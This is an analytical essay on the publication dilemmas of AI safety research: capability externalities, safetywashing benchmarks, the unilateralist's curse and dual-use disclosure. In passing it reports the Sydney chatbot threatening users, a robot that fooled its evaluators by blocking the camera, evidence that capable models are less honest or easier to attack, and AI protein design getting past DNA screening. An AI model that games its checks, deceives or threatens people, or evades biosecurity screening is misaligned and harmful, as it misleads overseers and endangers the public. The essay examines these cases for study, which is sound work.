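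Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and research on RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which would be 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to talk to, and that OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same result by training the model on examples of good conversations. He later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

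In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot called Sydney for its search engine, Bing, which threatened and insulted users. Outsiders believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that methods cheaper than RLHF couldn't produce a product fit to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF lacked some of its faults. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so its behaviour settled little.

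At the invented rate of 0.05 percentage points of catastrophe probability per week, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT comes to 0.05 to 0.2 points, and Habryka's to 0.4 to 0.8. Even the lowest of these figures is several times the harm that finding F could do. But few safety papers lead to anything like ChatGPT, and the researchers who developed RLHF didn't have to release a product. Christiano said Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot earlier and used it for research without attracting attention. He thought critics should object to the publicity, not the research.

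### Time lost now and regained later

Christiano also argued that some of the time lost when AI advances sooner is regained later. Developing and using AI's abilities sooner, he said, reduces the overhang, the unused potential that people could otherwise exploit in a rush later. In his example, AI looks a year more advanced than it otherwise would, but powerful AI arrives only half a year sooner, because hardware, investment and the training of new researchers still take time.

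So the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If later years are twice as valuable for safety as present ones, the two cancel:

−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

Later years could be more valuable because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and other people would take the risk more seriously. If the world gets back a fraction r of the lost time, and later time is w times as valuable, an early speed-up does no net harm when r × w is at least 1. Christiano thought most safety work in 2023 was worth less than a tenth of work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. If w is 10, getting back a tenth of the lost time is enough.

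He guessed that faster AI progress had been beneficial on balance until about GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and had probably been harmful since. However, he thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind about 2023. The people he was arguing with agreed there had been a turning point but placed it nearer GPT-2.

Both r and w are guesses. Another commenter thought closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early doesn't affect later capabilities. The second condition rarely holds, because impressive systems attract money and researchers. If an early speed-up brings in so much investment that r falls to 0.1, then with w at 2 the world recovers only a fifth of what it lost.

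A reader of Soares's note thought the important quantity was the time between understanding roughly how to build general AI and having one far beyond human ability. He guessed that doubling this period would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping real systems close to the limit of what is possible might lengthen it. A critic answered that people would probably build AI that capable before they understood how it worked, in which case the period wouldn't exist.

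### Harm without greater capabilities

Safety work can also do harm by changing how people use AI. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways alignment work could backfire. One is by advancing capabilities faster than safeguards. The other three could happen even if capabilities stayed the same.

Alignment work can create a false sense of security by making a system look safer than it is. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that people trained to grasp objects by rewarding it when it seemed to succeed. It learned to fool them by placing its hand between the camera and the object. A method can also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones, so that politicians and companies relax just before the danger grows. For this reason, Guest and colleagues think it may have been good that Microsoft didn't use RLHF to make Sydney behave. The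 chatbot did little damage, and its behaviour made more people take alignment seriously.

The "dangerous valley" problem arises because a company that releases an AI system keeps much of the profit but bears only part of the risk. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from a release and lose $100 billion if the system caused a disaster. It would release the system if the chance of disaster were below 10%. If society would gain $30 billion from the release and lose $10 trillion in a disaster, the release would be worth the risk to society only if that chance were below 0.3%.

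If the chance of disaster is 20%, the company does not release the system. If safety researchers reduce the chance to 5%, the company releases it, and society's expected loss is $500 billion for a gain of $30 billion. Although the research makes the system four times safer, it makes the world more dangerous because the company would not otherwise have released the system. If the researchers can reduce the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $10 billion and the release is worth it.

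An aligned system does what its developer wants, which is bad if the developer is a dictator. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. Better alignment makes the system more useful to a dictator's government and less likely to harm that government by accident.

All three problems affect the first term of Christiano's formula. If "safety progress" means better methods, a researcher can make a lot of it without reducing the probability of catastrophe. She should therefore ask what people will do differently once they have her method, and count only the resulting reduction in risk as a benefit.

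Guest and colleagues roughly ranked the four problems by expected harm, with the capabilities problem first, but they didn't estimate the size of any of them. They were confident that precautions could keep alignment work very beneficial overall. Most of their precautions are for governments and companies, such as outside audits and licences for dangerous systems. An easier one, which a researcher can take herself, is to state in her paper which dangers the method addresses and whether she expects it to work on more capable systems.

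### Updating the estimates

Christiano's figure of 1% is more than three years old, and by his own reasoning the harm should have grown since. He expected C to rise as more of the world prepared for AI, because the world would then lose more preparation with each lost month. If C is now 50 instead of 10 and his other factors are unchanged, capability externalities offset 5% to 50% of the value of safety work before any corrections. The factor A may also have changed. By one rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, but the rest of the field has also grown.

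The share of AI progress that comes from research is still uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software, including data and training methods such as RLHF. If software research accounts for half of what shortens timelines, rather than Christiano's figure of under 30%, his original range of 1% to 10% falls to 0.5% to 5%. This even split is a modelling assumption, but using it in place of his figure changes the answer much less than a new value for B or C would.

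AI systems that do safety research would change Soares's calculation the most. In the Forethought model, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, and each of them thinks 30 times as fast. Extra copies can't shorten a serial task, but at 30 times human speed, 25 years of pure thought would take ten months.

Experiments don't speed up in the same way, because they need computers and time to run. If a fifth of the 25 years is spent waiting for results, that part still takes five years, and the whole task takes about five years and eight months. The useful labour of the copies also grows more slowly than their number, since many of them would have the same ideas. If the useful labour of n copies grows as n^0.4, 30 copies do the work of about four.

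Such limits apply to capabilities research as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how limits on how much research can be done in parallel could slow or even prevent an explosion of progress after AI takes over AI research. It also notes that the AI systems might become better researchers, which would speed up progress even where extra copies don't help. Safety researchers gain time if capabilities research runs into these limits first, but if safety research does, Soares's worry applies again, over months instead of years.

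In Soares's model, a few lost weeks make no difference to someone who expects powerful AI within five years, because people can't complete 25 years of serial work in that time. The lost weeks do matter if AI systems can compress that work into a few years, but a month is then worth much more once such systems exist than before. A finding that brings them a month closer may do little harm if safety researchers get to use them for just as long, but losing a month from the period when the systems do most of the safety research could remove the equivalent of more than two years of human work.

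## Why a cautious rule might beat case-by-case estimates

Christiano thought that he and some of his critics disagreed by a factor of 100 about how much safety researchers accidentally advance capabilities. A researcher deciding whether to publish a paper has to make the same kind of guess about her own work, and her career depends on publishing. Even if she should choose the option with the best expected effect, she may not be the right person to estimate which option that is.

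Philosophers separate the standard for what makes an action right from the decision procedure, the rule a person follows in practice. Someone whose standard is to cause as little harm on the roads as possible will meet it better by never driving after drinking than by estimating after each party whether she is sober enough, because alcohol impairs the estimate as well as the driving. This is true even though she will sometimes pay for a taxi when she could have driven safely.

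Suppose a researcher makes 100 findings over her career. Publishing any one of 50 would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and publishing any one of the other 50 would raise it by 0.02 points. If she judges case by case and is keen to publish, she might publish all 50 good findings and 40 of the bad ones, which raises the probability by 0.3 points. If she instead follows a rule against publishing anything that measurably helps capabilities, she might publish only 20 good findings and 2 bad ones, which lowers the probability by 0.16 points even though 30 good findings go unpublished.

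A more careful researcher might publish all the good findings and only 10 bad ones. She would lower the probability by 0.3 points, which is more than she would by following the rule. With these invented numbers, her judgement does better than the rule as long as she publishes fewer than 17 of the bad findings. The argument for a cautious rule therefore depends on how badly researchers judge their own work and how well the rule sorts good findings from bad.

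### Hendrycks's rule

Hendrycks drew on this distinction in his exchange with Christiano. He agreed that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he didn't want researchers to pursue it by estimating the balance for each project. His reasons were that researchers are uncertain about the effects, reason towards the conclusions they want, and work in a competitive field that pays well for more powerful models. He thought they should instead aim for minimal capability externalities, though he acknowledged that he might just be particularly risk-averse.

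He also had the growth of the field in mind. A large number of researchers can follow an instruction to avoid measurable gains in capabilities, but if they are told to advance capabilities whenever they expect this to reduce risk later, almost anyone can justify almost anything.

His rule covers only general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficiency. He accepted that companies are quicker to release a system that seems safe, so safety research could bring dangerous AI closer without making any model more intelligent. But he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. He wrote that researchers should be "precautious but not self-defeating". A rule against every possible speed-up would also forbid talking about the dangers of AI, since this attracts attention and investment.

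### Measuring side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that a researcher measure both how much her method improves a safety score and how much it changes scores that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary photographs. If the safety score improves and the capabilities scores barely change, she has evidence that the method helps safety in particular.

Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model learned from. Safety is measured by a detection score, the chance that the detector rates a random unusual image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. Models that recognise ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to be better at spotting unusual ones. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy and a detection score of 75%. One method raises accuracy to 80% and the detection score to 79%, which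 is about what the trend predicts for any model that accurate. Another leaves accuracy at 70% and raises the detection score to 85%. Only the second makes the model safer than ordinary progress would have. Hendrycks estimated that, on this trend, even a model with perfect accuracy would have a detection score of only about 88%, so the field will need methods of the second kind anyway.

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can work on many neglected problems without advancing capabilities, and can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable models.

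The two measurements suit a new method, because a researcher can compare a model with and without it. They are much less useful for knowledge like finding F. The research on induction heads described how existing models work, so testing those models again would have shown no gain in capabilities. Its effect on capabilities came later, when the designers of H3 drew on it.

### The Safetywashing study

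Hendrycks also co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of AI safety, measure anything apart from capabilities. The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and combined them into one capabilities score per model, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

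| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
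| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capabilities. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

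They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capabilities. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success rate, is an example. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so accurate models do well on it even if they are poorly calibrated. This supports Hendrycks's preference for measuring side effects over arguing about them.

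But a correlation across models doesn't show what effect a particular paper will have. More capable models usually score better on TruthfulQA, but someone could teach one model to avoid misconceptions without improving it at anything else. Researchers can check for this by comparing methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep doing so once a benchmark became popular, because people would raise their scores more easily by using more capable models.

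Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised researchers to work on honesty rather than truthfulness in general, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to measure it. The test gives a model a reason to lie about a fact, asks about the same fact neutrally, and compares the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

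Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety benchmark appears to track general capability can depend on how it is scored. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. When the researchers averaged each model's success on harmful and harmless records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often models recognised harmless records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tried. On the benchmark's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

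A researcher who is allowed to choose measures after seeing her results can reintroduce the bias that the rule was supposed to remove, so she would have to commit to them beforehand. Other people would also have to use them, but the developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often didn't know whether anyone was using the safety benchmarks they had built.

More capable models can also be more dangerous in ways that safety scores miss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 only because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. These findings give some reason to watch capabilities separately, as Hendrycks's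 rule requires.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected that the rule leads people to choose the wrong projects, because it ranks one unit of safety progress without side effects above ten units that come with one unit of capabilities progress.

Hendrycks's goal of improving the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress may favour the second project too. Suppose the whole field has produced 100 units of safety progress and 1,000 units of capabilities progress, a ratio of 0.100. The first project raises the ratio to 101/1,000, or 0.101, and the second raises it to 110/1,001, or about 0.110. The second project improves the field's ratio more, even though the first has the better ratio of its own. So Hendrycks can't defend his rule by saying that it always picks the best project. He has to rely on his claim that researchers who are allowed to accept side effects will too often mistake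 one unit of safety for ten.

Christiano's point that useful safety work often makes better products also applies to honesty, since a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods is hard for a company like Google to sell. Hendrycks replied that models can become more honest without becoming more capable, and that he didn't mean commercial value by general capabilities. This distinction makes his rule practical because it lets researchers fix such faults, but the rule then leaves out any speed-up in AI development from better products attracting more investment.

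Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule against training bigger models, or otherwise advancing capabilities, on purpose to study their dangers sooner. Such work advances capabilities much more than safety research does by accident. Researchers can also wait to study more capable models until other people have built them. But if they avoid every topic with side effects, they may never get the benefits of studying those topics. He described even this narrower case as complicated and far from certain.

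### The burden of proof

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* recommended that researchers remain open to arguments for deliberately advancing capabilities, but that "the case should be overwhelming" before they act on one. Most people treat arguments for stealing the same way. They accept that stealing is sometimes necessary, but they need more than a merely plausible argument to justify it.

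The post's main reason was that investors, journals and the public all reward advances in capabilities. People therefore put more effort into finding arguments for them than into finding the flaws in those arguments.

If people are eager to find arguments for advancing AI capabilities, that could justify a high burden of proof. Suppose 20% of proposals to advance capabilities for the sake of safety would reduce risk. If people can find a plausible argument for 90% of these good proposals and 70% of the bad ones, hearing one raises the chance that a proposal is good from 20% to only 24%. If they can find an overwhelming argument for half of the good proposals but only 2% of the bad ones, hearing one raises the chance to 86%. Someone who judges by expected value should then demand very strong arguments, even if she gives harms no extra weight.

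Shah doubted that the incentives were so one-sided for alignment researchers, since they mostly had not been in his experience at DeepMind and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. He was more familiar with social pressure to work on safety, enjoyment of philosophical or mathematical puzzles, the wish to do something meaningful, and discomfort at perhaps helping to end humanity. He also thought that people had tried much harder to persuade alignment researchers to be cautious than to persuade them to advance capabilities.

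In the calculation, this would make a plausible argument stronger evidence. If people find one for only 30% of the bad proposals, hearing it raises the chance that a proposal is good from 20% to 43%. The proposal is still more likely to be bad than good, but the 20% was also an assumption. Shah disliked appeals to a burden of proof partly for this reason. He wanted his opponents to argue that the harm from lost time was larger than the benefit, not to assert it and then ask for extra scrutiny.

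One of the people Shah was debating thought that money and prestige do favour capabilities work, and said they had to work hard against their own wishful thinking. Shah suggested finding out what affects other researchers before prescribing rules for them. Nobody in the discussion had survey evidence, and the answer probably differs between a university and a company that sells AI.

### Leake's case for publishing almost nothing

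In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued for a much stricter rule, under which people would share nearly all their ideas and results about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Because nobody had yet built a system for sharing research this way, she advised most people to keep their ideas to themselves for the time being. She said anyone who found that too difficult could think about something other than AI.

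Leake believed that building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) is much harder than building an unaligned one, and that many more people, with much more money, are trying to build the unaligned kind. She also thought that any design for aligned AI is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so people who copy it carelessly will produce something dangerous. She suspected that careful thinkers are more likely to care about alignment and less likely to need other people's ideas, so publication would mostly help less careful people.

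Her test for an idea was whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. She rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to it can still do harm. She also rejected the excuse that one paper hardly matters, because the total risk depends on many small contributions.

Leake is right that small effects count, and expected-value estimates include them too. But her argument requires knowing whether those effects help or harm. Finding F has an 80% chance of helping, and she would presumably say that hardly any real finding is like that. Her near-ban therefore comes mostly from a belief that almost all publications do more harm than good, and someone who shared this belief would reach the same conclusion by weighing benefits against harms.

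One critic doubted that safety researchers have unusually good ideas compared with capabilities researchers at the leading companies. Leake replied that her argument only needed their ideas to be reasonably good. The critic answered that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so if the two groups are equally good at research, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed capabilities up by less than 10%. The critic estimated that safety research might slow down by 50% if safety researchers stopped publishing. The critic accepted that Leake's conclusion could follow if safety research often led to advances like RLHF, but disputed that it did.

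Christiano guessed that faster capabilities do ten times as much harm as equally faster safety research does good. If so, a 10% speed-up in capabilities is worse than a 50% slowdown in safety research. But safety researchers would cause that speed-up only by working on capabilities full-time. If they advance capabilities a tenth as much by accident, the speed-up is 1%, which does as much harm as slowing safety research by 10%. If silence slows safety research by 50%, as the critic supposed, it would then do five times as much harm as it prevented. Leake's rule does less harm only if accidental advances are more than half as large as deliberate ones, or if silence slows safety research much less than the critic supposed.

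### The unilateralist's curse

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also warns that any one group can advance capabilities without consulting the others. This would be a reason for caution even if every researcher were honest and unbiased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens too often, because the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens.

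In one of their examples, a group of scientists trying to make a vaccine accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Another of their examples is a real case from the late 1970s, when it is thought that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and all had kept it secret. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

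Suppose several teams have each made the same finding, and the true value of publishing it is −1 on some scale of harm and benefit. Each team's estimate is off by a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the errors lie between −1 and +1. A team publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is about 16%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N teams publishes is

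P = 1 − (1 − 0.159)ᴺ.

This gives 16% for one team, 58% for five and 82% for ten. Adding teams makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the highest estimate, which determines whether the research is published, more likely to be far too high.

### Deferring, voting and pooling

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. For example, the teams could defer to a single decision-maker. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it wouldn't protect anyone from that person's mistakes. The teams could also hold a majority vote, or share their estimates and act on the average.

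The next table applies these options to five teams, using the same random errors. It gives the chance that the finding is published if its true value is −1 and if it is +1.

| Who decides | Harmful finding (−1) | Useful finding (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any team can publish alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen team | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
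| Any team can block publication | 0.01% | 42% |

Voting and averaging do well in both columns, but they require the teams to know about one another. The teams may also have to discuss the finding to decide whether to reveal it, which can spread the information they are worried about. Biologists managed something similar in 1974, when many agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

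A vote also has to include the right people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the skills to join a project only because they decided early on that it was a bad idea. If safety researchers avoid a line of work because they fear it will speed up AI, a vote among the teams that pursued it leaves out many of the people most likely to object.

Teams that can't communicate can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that auction bidders have a similar problem, because the winner may have paid too much for something that everyone else valued less. A careful bidder therefore offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, a team can ask what publishing would be worth if no other team favoured it.

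Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each team should publish only if its estimate of a finding's value is above 0.54 when there are two teams, or above 1 when there are four. They assume that the true values of findings average zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates. With four teams, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that a finding worth −1 is published from 50% to 9%, while a finding worth +1 is still published 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* emphasises that the curse affects people who act on their first estimate, and that those who allow for their own fallibility already act more conservatively.

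### When one person can block publication

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If any of the five teams can block publication, the most pessimistic team decides, and a finding worth +1 stays secret 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

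A company that requires five reviewers to approve every safety paper gives each of them a veto. If no other team has made the finding, they will block too many useful papers, even if none of them is especially timid. They could correct for this by voting, or by letting a paper through when only one of them objects, and only mildly. If other teams have made the same finding, a veto may only affect who publishes it first.

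Some people doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that following the principle might not have made things better in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons. They suspect that little of that deference remains in modern science, where being first brings prizes. Machine learning, where researchers tend to publish quickly and openly, fits their description well.

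### Correcting an estimate

The curse changes what a researcher should believe about the value of publishing. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, someone who knows several teams' estimates should add them up and divide by the number of estimates plus one. The extra one stands for her starting assumption that an average finding is worth zero. If she knows only her own estimate of 1.5, publishing is worth 1.5/2 = 0.75 to her. If she learns that four other teams each estimated −0.5, it is worth

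(1.5 − 4 × 0.5) / 6 = −0.08,

so she withholds the finding. Her standard is still expected value, but she now has better evidence.

The correction can also favour publishing. A reviewer who estimates a paper's value at −0.5 would block it on her own judgement. If her four colleagues each estimate +1, the corrected value is (−0.5 + 4 × 1)/6 = +0.58, and she should let it through. Under a harm-avoidance rule, her colleagues' disagreement would never be a reason for her to be less cautious.

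In practice a researcher seldom knows other people's estimates and sees only that they haven't published. If four teams have considered publishing finding F and decided against it, that is evidence against her 80%. But other teams may not have published because they haven't discovered F, don't find it interesting or are still writing it up, and then their silence is only weak evidence about its dangers. If she is the only one who has F, there is no curse to correct for.

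The teams may also all make the same mistake, such as underestimating how much safety work speeds up AI. If their errors are identical, a harmful finding gets published 16% of the time whether there is one team or ten. Voting and averaging can't lower that figure, so the teams would need evidence from outside the group, or a rule that doesn't rely on their estimates.

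## When a publication helps both attackers and defenders

Deliberate misuse is easier to assess than the risk that a safety paper will help engineers build stronger AI, because nobody can list all the engineers who might use the paper. A researcher worried about misuse can ask who might use her finding to do harm, who might use it to prevent harm, and what each group would do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework from such questions in 2020. It leaves out benefits such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of AI companies, so a paper can do badly under the framework and still be worth publishing.

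### What each side gains

Publishing gives attackers little help if they would discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this only by the most capable attackers. A hostile government may employ researchers who could make the same discovery, but most fraudsters don't.

To use a paper, attackers must also notice it, understand it and complete any remaining work, which may be extensive and expensive. Publication is most helpful to people with enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to have made it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the author releases. A new insight mainly helps experts, while finished code or a trained model also helps people with less skill or money. Even a paper about defence can help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can look for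 ways around it.

A warning gives defenders nothing if they already know about the danger, and helps them more if the danger is one of many hidden flaws they would probably have missed. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a defence after reading the paper, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily it spreads.

The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

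Some knowledge is of almost no use to defenders. For example, a centrifuge design for enriching uranium would help a country build a bomb, but it wouldn't help its neighbors build better bomb shelters.

### Software flaws and social habits

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that people will use for another 24 months. Attackers who know about it can do 10 units of harm a month if nobody is protected. If she keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that they find it themselves, with 12 months left on average. The expected harm is

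0.4 × 12 × 10 = 48.

If she publishes, attackers know about the flaw from the start, but the program's maker immediately sends out a patch (a correction to the code) that protects 95% of users. The expected harm is then

24 × 10 × 0.05 = 12.

Now suppose she has found a way to exploit a habit that no patch can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. If only 10% of people change their habits after she publishes, the expected harm is 24 × 10 × 0.9 = 216, four and a half times what it would be if she had kept quiet.

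With these invented figures, publishing reduces harm only if fewer than 20% of people remain exposed. If attackers had a 90% chance of finding the weakness themselves, with 20 months left, the limit would rise to 75%. Under the strict harm-avoidance rule, she could publish neither finding, even though publishing the software flaw prevents three quarters of the expected harm.

### Why openness may protect less in AI

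Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security without checking that those arguments still applied to AI. AI can imitate people, so those who misuse it often exploit ordinary social life, which is much harder to change than code. By 2020 criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People could stop identifying one another by voice, but they would lose something useful. Warning the public about fake text also has a drawback, because people may stop believing true reports as well.

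Automatic detection may not work for long as a defence. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and build detectors. When the team filtered out the fake articles its detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. A detector for fake voices would also have to monitor people's calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones.

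Defenders may also need the paper less than attackers do. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers who could discover the finding themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They relied on examples and general reasoning and did not count papers.

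### GPT-2

The debate they were responding to began with GPT-2, which came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. In February 2019 OpenAI released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, but held back the larger versions and the training data. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it did this because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355 million parameter version in May, and the 774 million and 1.5 billion versions later. The process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

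*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that OpenAI wanted time to test the model for bias, and wanted to give other people time to prepare for misuse and get used to such models. OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse" while it waited, and this was one of its reasons for releasing the larger versions.

That result could mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the delay discouraged people who would have misused it, or that they misused it without anyone noticing. A researcher can't tell which without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

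Critics objected to the delay for several reasons. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous, but argued that researchers needed access to them to build defences. Grover's creators made a similar argument and added that malicious people could easily build their own models.

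Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that it was futile for OpenAI to withhold the model. They showed that a skilled outsider could copy it. But they also gave the copy to everyone who couldn't have made one, so withholding the model was futile partly because of what they did. As with the unilateralist's curse, OpenAI could keep the model restricted only as long as every other team able to rebuild it also chose not to release it.

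Gokaslan also objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several months. The comparison suggests a different problem with the delay, which is that OpenAI had no obvious date on which to end it. A software maker can often write a patch within a month, but in 2019 no similar fix was coming for people's willingness to believe fluent text.

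### Marginal risk

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, anyone could download the smaller versions or the students' copy. The danger of the release was therefore only whatever the full model added to these. This is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose criminals would steal $100 million next year with the tools they already have, and $103 million if a new model were available. The model's marginal risk is $3 million, even if criminals use it to steal $40 million, because they would have stolen the other $37 million without it.

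Marginal risk, the harm side of an expected-value calculation, is the difference in expected harm between the world with the release and the world without it. Someone who follows a harm-avoidance rule may care more about the $40 million of thefts that use her model than about that difference.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a way to assess marginal risk for models that anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

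1. Specify the threat, including who would do what.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the release adds.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research wasn't good enough to establish the marginal risk of such models for threats like cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps. Two studies can both be right if, for example, one shows that a model answers dangerous questions correctly and the other tests whether a search engine would have given the same answers.

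A researcher can go through the same steps for a paper, but she must choose what to compare it with. A finding may add a lot to what attackers could learn from textbooks but very little to what they could learn from last month's papers. If every author compares their work with last month's papers, attackers' total knowledge can grow even though no single paper adds much. Fifteen publications that each raise the expected harm by 5% together more than double it, since 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.08. One way to avoid this is to follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose the decision that would be good for the whole field.

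### The 2025 protein-design study

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 is a test case for the claim that openness protects less in AI. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous orders. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI tools for designing proteins might help someone get past this screening. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann confirmed that they could.

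The researchers delayed publication. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they took the problem to the leaders of two DNA companies and then formed a confidential group that included makers of screening software. After consulting Microsoft's security staff, they borrowed a procedure that computer emergency response teams use for newly discovered software flaws.

When deciding whom it could safely tell, the group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. This reasoning applies Shevlane and Dafoe's question about independent discovery to individuals.

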